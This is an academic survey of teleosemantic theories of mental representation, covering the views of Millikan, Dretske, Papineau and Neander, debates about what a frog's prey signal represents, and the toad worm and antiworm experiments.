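The rule also gives content to signals that no animal has made before. A bee's dance may combine an angle and a duration that no bee has combined before, but the rule that explains the success of earlier dances still applies to it. *Teleosemantics: Intentionality, Productivity, and the Theory of Meaning* presents this as Millikan's solution to the problem of productivity, which is how creatures can make and use indefinitely many new representations.

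This kind of correspondence is a sort of resemblance, which Fodor had rejected as a basis for representation. But only the relations have to match, so that dances with similar angles represent places in similar directions. The dance doesn't have to look like a field of clover. Matching relations could not fix content by themselves, because one can find a rule that pairs any set of signals with almost any equally large set of things. On Millikan's view, the history of selection narrows the choice, and the right rule is the one that explains why consumers succeeded when they did.

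The requirement of variation excludes the constant background, but not the things between the fly and the frog's signal, such as the light the fly reflects and its image on the retina. When the fly moves, these move too, so they vary with the signal just as the food does. One answer is that light and retinal images have never fed a frog. The Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that this is enough, since a frog doesn't catch prey unless it receives light from it, so the light also helps explain how the frog got fed.

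Millikan could reply that the light explains only how the signal arose. After that, the tongue will bring back food if there is food at the right spot, whatever happened at the retina. This reply depends on separating the producer's success from the consumer's, and it fits her 1989 claim that how a representation is produced is irrelevant to its content. Anyone who thinks the visual system's function bears on what its signals mean will not accept this reply.

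### Signals that are usually false

A signal can have a definite content on this theory even if it is hardly ever true. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose that a beaver loses 1 unit, in energy and feeding time, each time it dives, and that diving always keeps it safe. A beaver that stays on the surface when there is danger gets caught and loses 100 units. If danger accompanies a proportion p of splashes, a beaver that ignores a splash loses 100p units on average, while one that dives loses 1. Diving is better whenever 100p is greater than 1, which means whenever danger accompanies more than 1 splash in 100.

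Suppose that 95 splashes in 100 are false alarms. Over 100 splashes, a beaver that always dives loses 100 units and a beaver that never dives loses 500. Selection will favour the beavers that dive because of the five times there was danger. So the splash means danger, even though most splashes are false alarms.

If we looked for the condition that usually accompanies a splash, we would find falling branches and gusts of wind. Unlike Dretske's theory, Millikan's doesn't require a period during which every signal was true, or background conditions under which every signal would have been true.

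Splashes do have to correlate with danger to some degree. If danger were just as likely without a splash, listening for splashes would give a beaver no advantage. Suppose the chance of danger is 1 in 1,000 when there has been no splash. Diving then costs 1 unit and saves 0.1 on average, so diving is worthwhile only after a splash. The splash is usually a false alarm, but danger is 50 times as likely after a splash as without one.

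One might object that the splash means "there is a 5 per cent chance of danger", in which case the beavers' false alarms aren't false. Millikan can answer with her third step, which looks at the occasions when diving saved a beaver. On those occasions there was an actual predator, not merely a chance of one. This answer is less convincing if we want to explain why the habit of diving spread through the population. That explanation has to include both the benefit of the true alarms and the harm of the false ones, so it would naturally mention how often each occurred.

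Real mechanisms do fail this often. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of the blink reflex, which closes the eye when anything comes too near and may do so uselessly many times for every time it keeps something out. The proportion of successes a mechanism needs depends on its circumstances. In the beaver's case, it depends on how much less the beaver loses by diving than by being eaten.

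### The sender and the receiver

In *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Pain and Mann (2024) restate Millikan's theory as a five-part diagram. They call the producer the sender and the consumer the receiver. The parts correspond to the two examples as follows.

| Part of the diagram | Beaver | Frog |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | the beaver that splashes | the visual system |
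| Signal | the splash | the visual system's prey signal |
| Receiver | the beavers near by | the prey-catching system |
| State | danger near the splash | food at a certain spot |
| Effect | escape | a fed frog |

The receiver has the function of bringing about the effect, but the effect also depends on the state of the world, which the receiver can't observe directly. It can respond only to the signal, which the sender has the function of supplying. Suppose the receiver does better by varying its behaviour with the signal than by ignoring it. According to Pain and Mann, only a relation between the signal and the state can fully explain the improvement, and this relation is the basic kind of representation.

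The splash makes the beaver dive, and a beaver under water is hard to catch. These ordinary causes explain a single escape well, but to explain why diving after splashes has worked better than diving at other times, we also need the fact that splashes and danger tended to go together.

The sceptic can accept this and still refuse to call the relation representation in such a simple case. Pain and Mann think philosophers should clarify the notions of content that cognitive scientists already use to explain behaviour, rather than appeal to intuition, and they expect to find more than one such notion. On that approach, the case for calling the frog's signal a representation depends on whether doing so helps explain what frogs do.

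### Descriptive and directive content

In the diagram, the signal also has a relation to the effect it is supposed to help bring about. Pain and Mann call this relation directive and the signal's relation to the state descriptive.

Millikan introduces the distinction between directive and descriptive representations with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. The list is directive when someone uses it to decide what to buy, so if the bag doesn't match the list, the mistake is in the bag. The same list is descriptive when someone uses it as an inventory of what is in the bag, and a mismatch then means that the list is wrong.

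Millikan defines a representation as directive if it has the proper function of guiding the systems that use it so that they bring about the condition it represents. Desires are directive even though most may go unfulfilled and some, such as the desire to square the circle, can't be fulfilled. Similarly, sperm that never reach an egg still have a function.

A representation is descriptive because its truth condition must hold for its users to perform their functions in the way that selection favoured, not because of a function of its own. If I want to stay dry and I believe that there is an umbrella in the hall closet, the belief will help me only if the umbrella is there. The umbrella must also be there for me to conclude correctly, and not by luck, that Susan has returned it.

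In the simplest signals, the two kinds of content occur together. Millikan's example is the call a hen makes when it finds food. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it has the directive content "come here now and eat". It helps the chicks only if there is food, so it also has the descriptive content "here's food now". She named such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in *Doctor Dolittle* that faces both ways. By the same reasoning, the beaver's splash means both that there is danger and that the others should dive, and the frog's signal both locates the food and directs the tongue.

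Millikan thinks the hen's call, which both describes and commands, is simpler than a pure description or a pure command, rather than a combination of the two. To use a pure description, an animal must combine it with a goal, and to use a pure command, it must combine it with facts about its situation, so either one requires practical inference. The hen's call sends the chick straight to where the hen has found food, without the chick having to form a belief about food, consult its desire to eat, and work out where to go. If this is right, separate beliefs and desires probably evolved later, from states that both described and commanded.

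Millikan suspects that people still have pushmi-pullyu states. An intention to leave at noon guides what someone does, and they can also use it to predict where they will be at noon and plan around that. The directive and descriptive contents are the same here, unlike in the hen's call, so storing them separately as a goal and a prediction would waste space in the brain. She presents this as a hypothesis that brain research would have to test.

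However, it isn't obvious when a signal is purely descriptive. Beliefs wouldn't have evolved unless they helped people to do something, so one could argue that every belief also directs people to produce some effect. Pain and Mann reply that a purely descriptive signal doesn't prompt any single action. Someone who believes there is an umbrella in the closet may go there on a wet day, but may only draw a conclusion about Susan on a dry one. But one can describe an effect so generally that it fits every use of the belief, as in "Do whatever suits there being an umbrella in the closet." The definitions alone don't determine whether this counts as one action or many.

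Most of the philosophical literature has focused on descriptive representations. Ward (2026) objects that this leaves out much of what neuroscientists and psychologists treat as representation, including motor commands and error signals.

### Learned concepts and language

Millikan uses derived functions to account for new thoughts, such as a belief about an umbrella, which are not inherited, unlike the system that makes a frog's prey signals. A belief gets its function from the mechanisms that form and use beliefs. She applies this account even to the belief that persimmons cure mumps and the desire to climb Mount Everest backward. When the whole system works properly, it produces beliefs that are true and desires whose fulfilment would benefit the person who has them.

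Learning may also give a state a function more directly. Pain and Mann describe a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Food reliably followed its earlier presses, which made it more disposed to press the lever than to do other things. They regard this as selection among dispositions, in which a behaviour's "ancestors" are earlier instances of it in the same animal. On this view, the rat's disposition has the function of pressing the lever, even though none of the rat's own ancestors ever saw a lever.

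The theory can now explain why it is a mistake to take crumpled paper for a cat. The consumers of the CAT state are the systems that use it in planning and inference. Someone in that state may call the cat by name or decide to keep pet mice indoors. When such responses succeed in the usual way, they succeed because there is a cat. Paper can also cause the state, but it has never explained the success of these responses, so it isn't part of the content and the person has made a mistake.

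This explanation is less developed than the one for the frog. The frog's signal has one main use, but a concept has indefinitely many, and some uses of the concept of a cat would have succeeded just as well with another animal. For example, a hedgehog may like a saucer of milk as much as a cat does. Millikan has to say either that the uses together single out cats or that the mechanisms for forming concepts do. Both answers require an account of how people learn concepts, which the theory of functions doesn't provide.

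According to *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, Millikan lists six ways in which human representations differ from those of simpler creatures. The time of a beaver's warning splash represents the time of the danger, whereas a sentence can be about last Tuesday. People can also store a representation for later, draw inferences from it, and recognize that two representations concern the same thing. They can give a command that doesn't describe anything. They can also deny something, but a beaver has no splash for "no danger".

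In language the producer and the consumer are separate individuals again. Speakers copy words and grammatical patterns, though rarely whole sentences, and a pattern stays in use only if its effects continue to suit both speakers and hearers. In *The Language–Thought Partnership*, Millikan calls these effects stabilizing functions. Roughly, the function of indicative sentences is to produce true beliefs in hearers, the function of imperatives is to get hearers to comply, and the function of questions is to get true answers.

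A sentence, like a beaver's warning splash, can be false without losing its function. But nobody could learn a language if too many of the sentences they heard were false. Lying is possible because a speaker's purpose can conflict with the function of the words. The liar wants to produce a false belief, but uses a form of sentence that people keep using because it produces true beliefs often enough.

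Millikan thinks that some sentences describe and direct at once, as when a parent tells a child, "We don't eat peas with our fingers." She uses the same idea to explain a case in which the chair says, "The meeting is adjourned", but the members ignore this and debate three more motions. The meeting seems to have been adjourned, yet something about the sentence also seems untrue. On her account the sentence has two truth conditions. The first is met, because the person entitled to adjourn the meeting is doing so at a proper time. The second is that the proceedings then end, as the sentence leads people to expect, and they don't. The members have also disobeyed the sentence, since it directs them to stop.

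## 1984 to 1997: rival theories and the dispute over what the frog represents

Millikan had stopped looking for a signal's content among its causes, but Fred Dretske still thought natural information was the right starting point, provided that biology could explain how a representation can be false. A state can't indicate something that isn't so, but it can have the function of indicating something and fail to do it. In a 1986 paper and his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

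### Dretske's revised theory

Feser (2010) explains the change with Dretske's doorbell. Even when a faulty bell rings by itself, we take the ring to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to signal that. Dretske called this functional meaning. Doorbells, like maps and gauges, get their functions from people, so he looked for natural functions that arise from an organism's needs.

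Roughly, his proposal is that states of type R represent condition C if and only if some process, such as learning, recruited Rs to indicate C and to cause a bodily movement M. Suppose a young bird's visual system goes into state R when an orange caterpillar is in front of it, and R at first has no effect on what the bird does. These caterpillars taste foul, and after a few mouthfuls R makes the bird turn away. Conditioning has connected R to that movement because R indicated orange caterpillars, so indicating them is now R's function. If a curled orange leaf later puts the bird into R, the bird misrepresents the leaf. As Stich explains the theory, a state that has acquired such a function and helps to shape behaviour is a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

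In 1995 Dretske gave a version of his theory for properties that have many values. A system represents a property F if it has the function of indicating F, and it performs this function by going into a different state for each value of F. For example, part of the visual system may go into a different state for each orientation of a line.

Dretske's strict definition of indication creates a difficulty for the theory. Selection can't favour a state for doing something that no state of its type has ever done. So R must have indicated caterpillars while the bird was learning, and nothing else could have caused R then. The aeroplane that might have flown over during the child's lessons raises a similar problem. Fodor doubted that real cases meet this condition often enough, since the same state can be mistaken later. Dretske could reply that leaves fell outside the channel conditions, but he would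 have to specify those conditions without mentioning mental states, such as the bird's paying attention. He sometimes wrote of the "maximally indicated state", as though indication came in degrees, but he never developed the idea. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) concluded that the attempt to get representation by combining correlation with function fails, although he thought parts of the failure pointed towards a better theory.

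### The magnetic bacteria

Dretske himself found a different problem in ocean bacteria that thrive only without oxygen. Each bacterium contains tiny magnets (magnetosomes) that line it up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so a bacterium that follows it swims down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may follow the magnet upwards and die.

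This seems to be what Dretske was looking for, "nature's way of making a mistake", though whether it is a mistake depends on which of several things the magnetosomes have the function of indicating. The table compares the bar magnet case with an invented one in which the Earth's field is undisturbed but a current has carried oxygen into the sediment.

| What the state represents | Bar magnet | Oxygen in the sediment |
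|---|---|---|
| oxygen-free water in this direction | false | false |
| the Earth's magnetic north in this direction | false | true |
| the local magnetic field runs in this direction | true | true |

If the content concerns only the local field, the bar magnet causes no error, because the bacterium represents the field correctly even though it dies. Dretske saw that his theory gave no reason to prefer one candidate content to another. Selection favoured the magnetosomes because they indicated oxygen-free water, but they did that by indicating the direction of the field, so selection also favoured them for indicating the field.

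Tyler Burge criticized Dretske in 2010 for using the concept of representation so widely, and de Sá Pereira agrees with him that applying it to bacteria and protozoa makes it trivial. But denying that bacteria represent anything would not remove the problem, which also arises in human perception. When someone looks at a chair, the light from it and the activity in the retina also carry information about it to the brain, so a theory based on information has to explain why the person represents the chair and not the light.

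Dretske first considered a bacterium that could find oxygen-free water by sensing dim light as well as magnetic north. Its inner state would no longer have the function of indicating magnetic north alone, but it could still have the function of indicating magnetic north or dim light. A third sense would only add another condition to the list. Dretske therefore proposed in 1986 that a creature has states with determinate content only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distal feature. There would then be no fixed list of proximal conditions that such a state could represent instead.

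Barry Loewer objected in 1987 that a creature stops learning when it dies. By then it has acquired a finite number of routes, and one can list them all. Dretske might also count the routes the creature could have learned, but Loewer wasn't sure this would work. One reason for doubt is that an animal could learn to use the same state for something else. Dretske would already need to know what the state represented to tell a new route to the old content from a change of content.

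The appeal to learning also oddly implies that inborn perceptual states can't misrepresent anything. By 1988 Dretske had restricted the learning requirement to content that explains behaviour. R causes the bird to turn away because of what R indicated earlier in that bird's life, whereas a bacterium has its magnets because of what happened to its ancestors. The distinction is reasonable, but it left him without an account of how inborn perception represents distant things. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske failed to show that even learned states can misrepresent.

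### Papineau's theory: desires first

David Papineau published a theory in 1984, the year of Millikan's book, and developed it until 1993. In *Is Representation Rife?*, he recalls that he began with human beliefs and desires rather than with simple organisms. Many philosophers of the 1970s were functionalists, who held that a belief or a desire is an inner state with certain typical causes and effects. On that view, the fact that a belief is about Lima seemed to make no difference to how the belief works. Including causes and effects outside the head didn't help, because deceptive appearances also cause beliefs, and thwarted desires also have effects. Papineau therefore considered only the causes and effects that these states are biologically supposed to have.

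Papineau treats functions as effects, so he starts with desires. Selection favoured a desire, or the ability to form it, because it produced a certain effect, and that effect is the desire's satisfaction condition. The desire for food has the function of getting us food, so its content is that we have food. A belief has no particular effect of its own, because what someone does with the belief that there is food in the fridge depends on what they want. Its function is to help desires achieve their effects. Papineau therefore takes a belief's truth condition to be the condition under which the actions it prompts would satisfy the desires that combine with it. If a hungry person's belief leads them to the fridge, and going there will satisfy their hunger only if there is food in it, then the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

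In *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, the Spanish translation of a 1998 article, Papineau points out that the principle that true beliefs lead to satisfied desires is like one equation with two unknowns. Something else has to fix one of the unknowns first, and for Papineau that is the function of desires.

On Papineau's theory, the causes of a belief play no part in fixing its content. A forgetful man who walks to the fridge for ice cream believes that there is ice cream in it now, even if last week's ice cream usually causes such beliefs in him. But some beliefs may be useful because they are false. Someone about to be attacked may fight better if he believes that he will not be hurt, a belief that is most useful when he probably will be. If helping him fight were the belief's only function, the theory would give it the wrong truth condition. Papineau therefore ignores any such special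 function and uses only the standard one of satisfying desires.

New desires are a more serious problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots as horns. Probably nobody has ever wanted this before, so selection can't have favoured the desire for its effects. Other desires, such as the desire for rain tomorrow or for immortality, can't bring about what is desired. Still others reduce fitness if they are satisfied. A desire to kill one's children may well cause a person to do it, but natural selection won't have favoured the desire for that reason.

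Papineau counts learning as a kind of selection, which helps to explain how someone acquires a desire for ice cream, but not a desire that occurs for the first time or one that can never be satisfied. The usual solution is to give concepts their own content and let people combine them, so that anybody with concepts of carrots, trees and dancing can form the strange desire that involves all three. But Papineau's theory applies to whole beliefs and desires, and concepts get their content from their role in these. He can say that concepts which have acquired content from ordinary beliefs and desires can then be combined in new ways. According to the encyclopedia, he would still need to justify treating the belief about the fridge as a whole but a terrorist's desire to blow up a plane with explosives in his shoe as a combination. Otherwise, the distinction seems to exist only to save the theory.

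### Three kinds of indeterminacy

Dretske, Millikan and Papineau all need history to settle what a state, or the system that uses it, is for. Fodor, who had written a teleological theory himself but soon gave it up, argued in 1990 that history can't settle what the frog's detector is for. Suppose that nearly every small, dark, moving thing where frogs evolved was a fly. Snapping at flies was then just as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, because these were the same occasions. Fodor concluded that biology doesn't favour describing the detector as a fly detector over describing it as a detector of small dark things. If a pellet goes past, the frog's signal is false under the first description and true under the second.

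Whether the frog represents flies or small dark things is a problem about features that always occur together. The distinction between selection of and selection for does much to solve it, just as it separates the heart's pumping from its thumping. Papineau adds that if biologists cared only about when a trait was useful, and not about why, any feature that happened to be present whenever the frog ate would be as good a candidate as these two, even the feature of being either a fly or a grand piano. Nobody thinks that this possibility undermines biology in general.

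Fodor later replied that some features can't occur separately, even in principle. Every triangle has both three angles and three sides, and he assumed that, as a matter of natural law, every creature with a heart has a kidney. Yet we can think of one feature without thinking of the other. The encyclopedia's answer depends on whether the two features have different causal powers. Hearts and kidneys do different things, so having one can matter to selection in a way that having the other does not. If having three angles and having three sides have exactly the same powers, they are arguably one property that we represent in two ways. That is enough for a theory of what our concepts refer to, but another theory would have to explain how the two ways of thinking differ.

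A different indeterminacy arises because one trait can help an animal through a series of effects. In 1995 Neander illustrated this with an antelope gene that spread for the following reasons:

1. it altered the shape of the antelope's haemoglobin;
2. this increased the oxygen the animal took up;
3. with more oxygen, the antelope could move to higher ground;
4. on higher ground it found richer summer pasture; and
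5. with better food it was healthier and left more offspring.

All of these effects helped the gene spread, so there was selection for each of them. In the same way, the frog's detector responded to small dark things, which helped the frog catch them, and catching them fed it and allowed it to reproduce. Asking what the detector was selected for therefore can't settle whether it represents the small dark thing or the food, because both figure in the explanation. The indeterminacy would remain even if half the small dark things in the pond had been specks of dirt, because it doesn't depend on being small and dark occurring together with being food.

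Neander called contents near the beginning of such a series low (for example, "small, dark, moving thing") and those further along high (for example, "frog food"). In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman (2021) reports an observation by Manolo Martínez about what each choice of content achieves. To illustrate, suppose a frog's signal occurs 100 times, 98 of these involve a small, dark, moving thing, and 70 of those things are food worth 1 unit each.

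- If the signal means "small, dark, moving thing", it is true 98 per cent of the time, and a true signal is worth 70/98, or about 0.71 units, on average.
- If it means "food", it is true only 70 per cent of the time, but a true signal is worth 1 unit.

The frog's signal is more reliable if it has low content, but its being true is more valuable if it has high content. Both facts are part of the history of selection, and that history doesn't determine which matters more.

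The bacteria example raised the problem of distal and proximal causes, which concerns the chain of causes leading to a state rather than a series of effects like the antelope's. A frog detects a fly by responding to light from the fly, so if selection favoured the frog's visual system for responding to flies, selection also favoured the system for responding to that light. Again, both links contributed causally, so asking what the system was selected for excludes neither. Neander later argued that selection favoured the response to light as a means to the response to the fly, and not the other way round.

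Millikan thought that considering the consumer solved Dretske's puzzle. The systems that use the magnetosome's pull do their job only if it points towards less oxygen, whether or not that direction is also north. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that the consumer makes the difference. The function of a frog's prey-catching motor system can be described as turning the frog towards food or as turning it towards small dark things, so the same choice of descriptions arises for the consumer as for the producer. Millikan's appeal to Normal conditions, the ones that explain how the consumer succeeded, is what selects food as the content. Her theory can therefore still yield a definite content if those conditions are definite enough.

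### The infected fly

In 1990 Hall argued that these contents are too specific. A frog that eats an infected fly may die, and a frog that snaps while a crow is nearby may be killed. Snapping helped ancestral frogs to reproduce only when the fly was healthy and there was no crow. If the content includes everything that success required, the frog's signal means something like "uninfected food there, and no crow nearby".

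Neander made the same point in 1995 about male hoverflies, which chase females. A chase contributed to later generations only if the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. Millikan's theory therefore seems to imply that a male misrepresents a female if she is infertile or if a bat is about to eat her.

Millikan's mapping rule excludes oxygen and gravity because they don't vary with the signal. It doesn't so easily exclude the condition that the food is uninfected, because a signal for a different spot could represent uninfected food there just as well as food. According to Bergman, Millikan later added that the producer must be able to detect whatever the signal represents. Martínez replied that, in the sense of "detect" she needs, producers can generally detect these highly specific conditions too. For example, if detecting food requires only that the signal make food more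 likely, then the frog also detects uninfected food, since its signal makes that more likely as well.

### The kimu

In 1992 Paul Pietroski objected that the benefit may have nothing to do with what an animal notices or wants. He imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives one of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. Its descendants inherit the mechanism and enjoy the sensation, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, perhaps the sunrise or some flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the kimu that climb avoid them.

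Pietroski thinks B obviously represents red and the kimu like looking at red things. But seeing red has never helped a kimu to survive. Climbing the hill helped because there were no snorf there, so on Millikan's theory B means that there are no snorf in that direction, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. A living kimu may never have met a snorf and may not recognize one. Pietroski also suggests a test in which someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf. He expects the kimu to walk eagerly over to it.

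Millikan accepts that B means "fewer snorf this way". She says that we must distinguish the property a state represents from the property that causes it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could not think that there is food in some direction, since nothing can see that a plant is nutritious. This is a fair challenge to causal theories, which also have to explain how people could think about water before they knew its chemical composition. But a tortoise goes on to eat the food, whereas the kimu never meet the snorf.

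Price (2001), whose own teleological theory rests on a detailed account of functions, defends Millikan's verdict on different grounds. She thinks we ascribe contents to make sense of behaviour, and that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see something red. The encyclopedia replies that people climb hills to watch the sunrise and nobody finds this puzzling. It also questions whether cognitive scientists, who try to explain how animals perceive and act, ascribe contents to make behaviour look reasonable.

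The flag test is less decisive than Pietroski suggests. If B means that there are no snorf ahead, then the flag gives the kimu a false representation, and they will walk into the crowd just as they would if they merely liked red. Millikan and Price have more difficulty explaining why the mistake persists. They have to say that kimu cannot represent snorf correctly when something red is nearby, while someone who says that the kimu like red needs no further assumption.

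### Papineau's answer

The same difficulty seems to threaten Papineau's theory, which also rests on benefits. People often want sex without wanting children, although selection would not have favoured the desire if it had never led to children. Papineau answers by applying to desires an idea that Neander introduced with the antelope example. She accepted that all the gene's effects are functions, but asked which failure would show that the gene itself was malfunctioning. If an antelope doesn't take up more oxygen, the fault may lie in its lungs. The gene must be malfunctioning only if it fails to alter the haemoglobin. Neander used this idea to argue that the frog represents something small, dark and moving.

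When a hungry person lifts a spoon, their arm moves, food enters the mouth and reaches the stomach, they digest it, they stay healthy, and eventually they may have children. The content of their desire is getting food into the stomach, because the desire is supposed to achieve that result regardless of what the person believes. The arm movement doesn't qualify because it depends on the belief that there is food on the spoon. With a different belief, the same desire would have led them to the cupboard. Nor does digestion, since a failure to digest the food is due to the gut and not the desire. By the same reasoning, the content of the desire for sex is sex rather than conception, because a failure to conceive may be due to the reproductive organs.

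Papineau offers an explanation of why we desire things such as food and warmth rather than reproduction itself. An ideal creature would work out which action would leave the most offspring. Our ancestors couldn't do that calculation, so selection favored nearer goals that usually went with reproductive success. He points out that we keep these goals even when we learn that they don't help us reproduce. Someone who discovers that beer reduces their chances of having children may go on drinking it.

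This also gives Papineau a plausible way to agree with Pietroski about the kimu. Even if a snorf climbed the hill one morning and ate a kimu that was enjoying the sunrise, the kimu's desire would still have performed its own function. So its satisfaction condition would be the sight of red, not safety from snorf.

### Is there a fact about what the frog represents?

Once desires have definite contents, beliefs can get theirs from them. If an animal wants a fly, and a belief makes it put out its tongue, the belief is that a fly is within reach, because only then would the action satisfy the desire. But philosophers usually describe the frog as having no separate beliefs and desires, only one kind of stimulus producing one state, which produces one kind of behaviour. Papineau concluded in 1998 that such a frog's signal doesn't definitely represent a fly, or food, or a small dark thing. Daniel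 Dennett had argued in 1995 that indeterminacy in cases like this is harmless.

Papineau argues that a theory could work for people but not for frogs, even though frogs' functions seem simpler. The functions of the frog's parts may be definite without being the kind that fix content, which may require a more complicated mind. He also thinks the frog has been a bad test case. Common sense has no settled view of what the frog represents, so conflict with common sense doesn't count against a theory here. Fodor expected a good theory to give the content as "fly", Millikan was satisfied with "food", Neander argued for "small, dark, moving thing", and Nicholas Agar combined the last two as "small, dark, moving food".

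Bergman argues that the best explanation for this disagreement is that the frog's signal has no definite content. He compares the signal to a vague word, which can be meaningful even though some of its boundaries are unsettled. The disagreement is weaker evidence than he suggests. Philosophers also disagree about what functions are and whether detectors represent, so they might disagree about the frog even if its signal had one definite content.

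In *Is Representation Rife?* Papineau modifies his position. He cites physiological research suggesting that a frog has separate visual channels for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and jumping away from threats, and that damage can affect one ability without the others. The system that turns the frog's head and shoots out its tongue has its own function, catching flies, which it can perform even if the frog then fails to swallow or digest them. So the signal can mean "fly" after all, but only as part of the system for catching prey. As part of a larger system that also swallows, it means something that will fill the stomach, and as part of one that also digests, it means a source of nutrients.

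On this view, one signal can be both true and false. If a frog swallows a harmless pellet, the signal was true for the system that fills the stomach and false for the system that nourishes the frog. Papineau defends this by saying that we ascribe contents to keep track of when behaviour will have certain results, and we may be interested in several results. The history of selection still determines the content once someone has specified the system, so this isn't quite the arbitrariness that Fodor complained of. But human beliefs could also have several contents on this view. Papineau admits that a belief about a possible sexual partner would represent a possible co-parent if we considered it as part of a larger system for conceiving children. To keep human contents definite, he has to insist that only the system of beliefs and desires counts. The history of selection doesn't supply that restriction,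 since it favoured the larger system too.

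## 1995 to 2017: Neander's theory that causes fix content

Millikan and Papineau both explained a state's content by what the state helps to bring about. They also argued that any theory based on functions must do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines their argument as follows.

1. A thing's function is whatever selection favoured things of its type for doing.
2. What a thing does is one of its effects.
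3. The causes of a mental state are not among its effects.
4. So no function can concern the causes of a mental state.

If this argument is right, Dretske's plan to combine functions with information could never have worked. Nicholas Shea accepted the argument in 2007 and added a separate requirement about information. Karen Neander rejected the argument. In 1995 she had concluded that the frog's detector represents a "small, dark, moving thing" by asking which failure would show that the detector was malfunctioning. Her later work, above all *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), supports a similar content on different grounds, by appealing to functions of responding to particular causes.

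### Response functions

The pancreas releases insulin when blood sugar rises. A pancreas that released insulin at random would endanger the animal, so selection favoured releasing it in response to raised blood sugar. A full description of the pancreas's function therefore has to mention the cause, raised blood sugar, as well as the effect, the release of insulin. Neander thinks that perceptual systems also have functions of this kind, which she calls response functions. In her sense, a thing responds to whatever causes it to do something.

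A system can have the function of responding to a particular cause. The word "effect" makes this easy to miss, but selection favours dispositions, and a disposition has a trigger as well as a result. Suppose that something red in front of a person's eyes causes their visual system to enter a state, RED. If selection favoured earlier visual systems partly for that disposition, then one function of the system is to enter RED in response to red. On Neander's theory, RED therefore represents red, or more exactly the presence of red in the part of the visual field that the relevant pathway covers.

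Millikan could accept that visual systems have response functions and still deny that these fix content. She holds that a state's content is the condition under which the systems that use the state succeed in the way selection favoured, whereas Neander holds that it is the cause to which the system producing the state is supposed to respond. Both theories now rest on selected functions, so the argument from effects can't settle which of them is right.

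Neander still has to explain why RED represents a red tomato's colour and not the light that the tomato reflects. Her answer consists of two conditions. A representation R in a sensory-perceptual system S has the descriptive content C, and not some nearer item P in the causal chain, if

1. selection favoured S for producing R in response to C; and
2. wherever selection favoured S for producing R in response to P as well as C, it favoured the response to P because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

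The visual system can respond to a tomato's colour only by responding to light, so selection for one response was also selection for the other. But the system responds to the colour by responding to the light, not the other way round. So the content is red, not the light or the retinal image.

The order of the conditions matters. Toads got food by responding to small dark things, and getting food allowed them to have offspring. If being an end that the response served were enough to make something its content, the content would move from the visible thing to food and then to reproduction. The requirement of a selected response prevents this. A toad's visual system has never been sensitive to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a system for a disposition that no system of its type has had. Food value is therefore ruled out before the question of means and ends arises.

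For Neander, what matters is which of the worm's properties cause the toad's response. Worms are nutritious, but a worm that looked and moved the same and had no food value would have had the same effect on the toad's eyes. The same reasoning excludes Hall's requirement that the fly be uninfected, and it implies that the kimu, which climb hills at the sight of red, represent red.

The theory also avoids a difficulty Dretske faced. Neither condition requires R to have occurred only when C was present, even during selection. Selection requires only enough occasions on which C caused R and the animal benefited. Neander therefore doesn't have to specify channel conditions or a learning period without mistakes.

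### Worms and antiworms

Philosophers had mostly argued about the frog without consulting the physiology. Neander used research on toads, which catch prey in much the same way. Jörg-Peter Ewert and his colleagues began this research in the early 1960s by treating the toad's brain as a black box and counting the animal's responses as various objects moved past it.

A toad that notices prey turns towards it, follows it, fixes its eyes on it and snaps, then gulps and cleans its mouth. Toads seldom turn towards objects that lack the features of prey, so researchers can conveniently measure what toads treat as prey by counting their turns. In *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978) compared such counts with the firing of cells in the toad's visual system.

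The objects were black figures moving against a white background, 7 centimetres from the toad's eyes in the behavioural tests. Each series began with a square 2.5 millimetres wide. In one series the experimenters lengthened the square along its direction of movement, to up to ten times its original length, so that it travelled like a crawling worm. In the other they lengthened it across the direction of movement, so that the same stripe travelled like an upright post moving sideways. They called the first kind of stripe a worm and the second an antiworm.

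Averaged over 20 toads, the number of turns fell continuously as the crosswise stripe grew longer. Lengthening the stripe in its direction of movement, within limits, made it more like prey to the toads. For each pair of stripes, the paper measured the preference as

D = (W − A) / (W + A),

where W is the response to the stripe moving lengthwise and A the response to the same stripe moving crosswise. To take invented numbers, a toad that turned 30 times a minute towards one and 10 times towards the other would have a D of 20/40, or 0.5. A toad that never turned towards the crosswise stripe would have a D of 1.

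The physiologists then looked for cells that made the same distinction. They recorded from 30 retinal cells, ten in each of three classes, and from 21 cells in the pretectal thalamus. In the optic tectum, a midbrain region containing maps of the visual field, they recorded from 20 cells of one class and 18 of another, which is now usually written T5.2.

The firing of every cell class had a correlation of 0.9 with the toads' turning for the lengthwise stripes. For the crosswise stripes, the correlation was 0.2 for the thalamic cells, between 0.3 and 0.8 for the three retinal classes, 0.5 for the other tectal class, and 0.9 for T5.2. These correlations compare average curves over only five stripe lengths, and the cells belonged to paralysed animals, so on their own the correlations are modest evidence that T5.2 cells are involved in recognizing prey. Ewert and colleagues also stressed that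 the cells were selective but not specific, because none of the cells they recorded responded to one shape alone.

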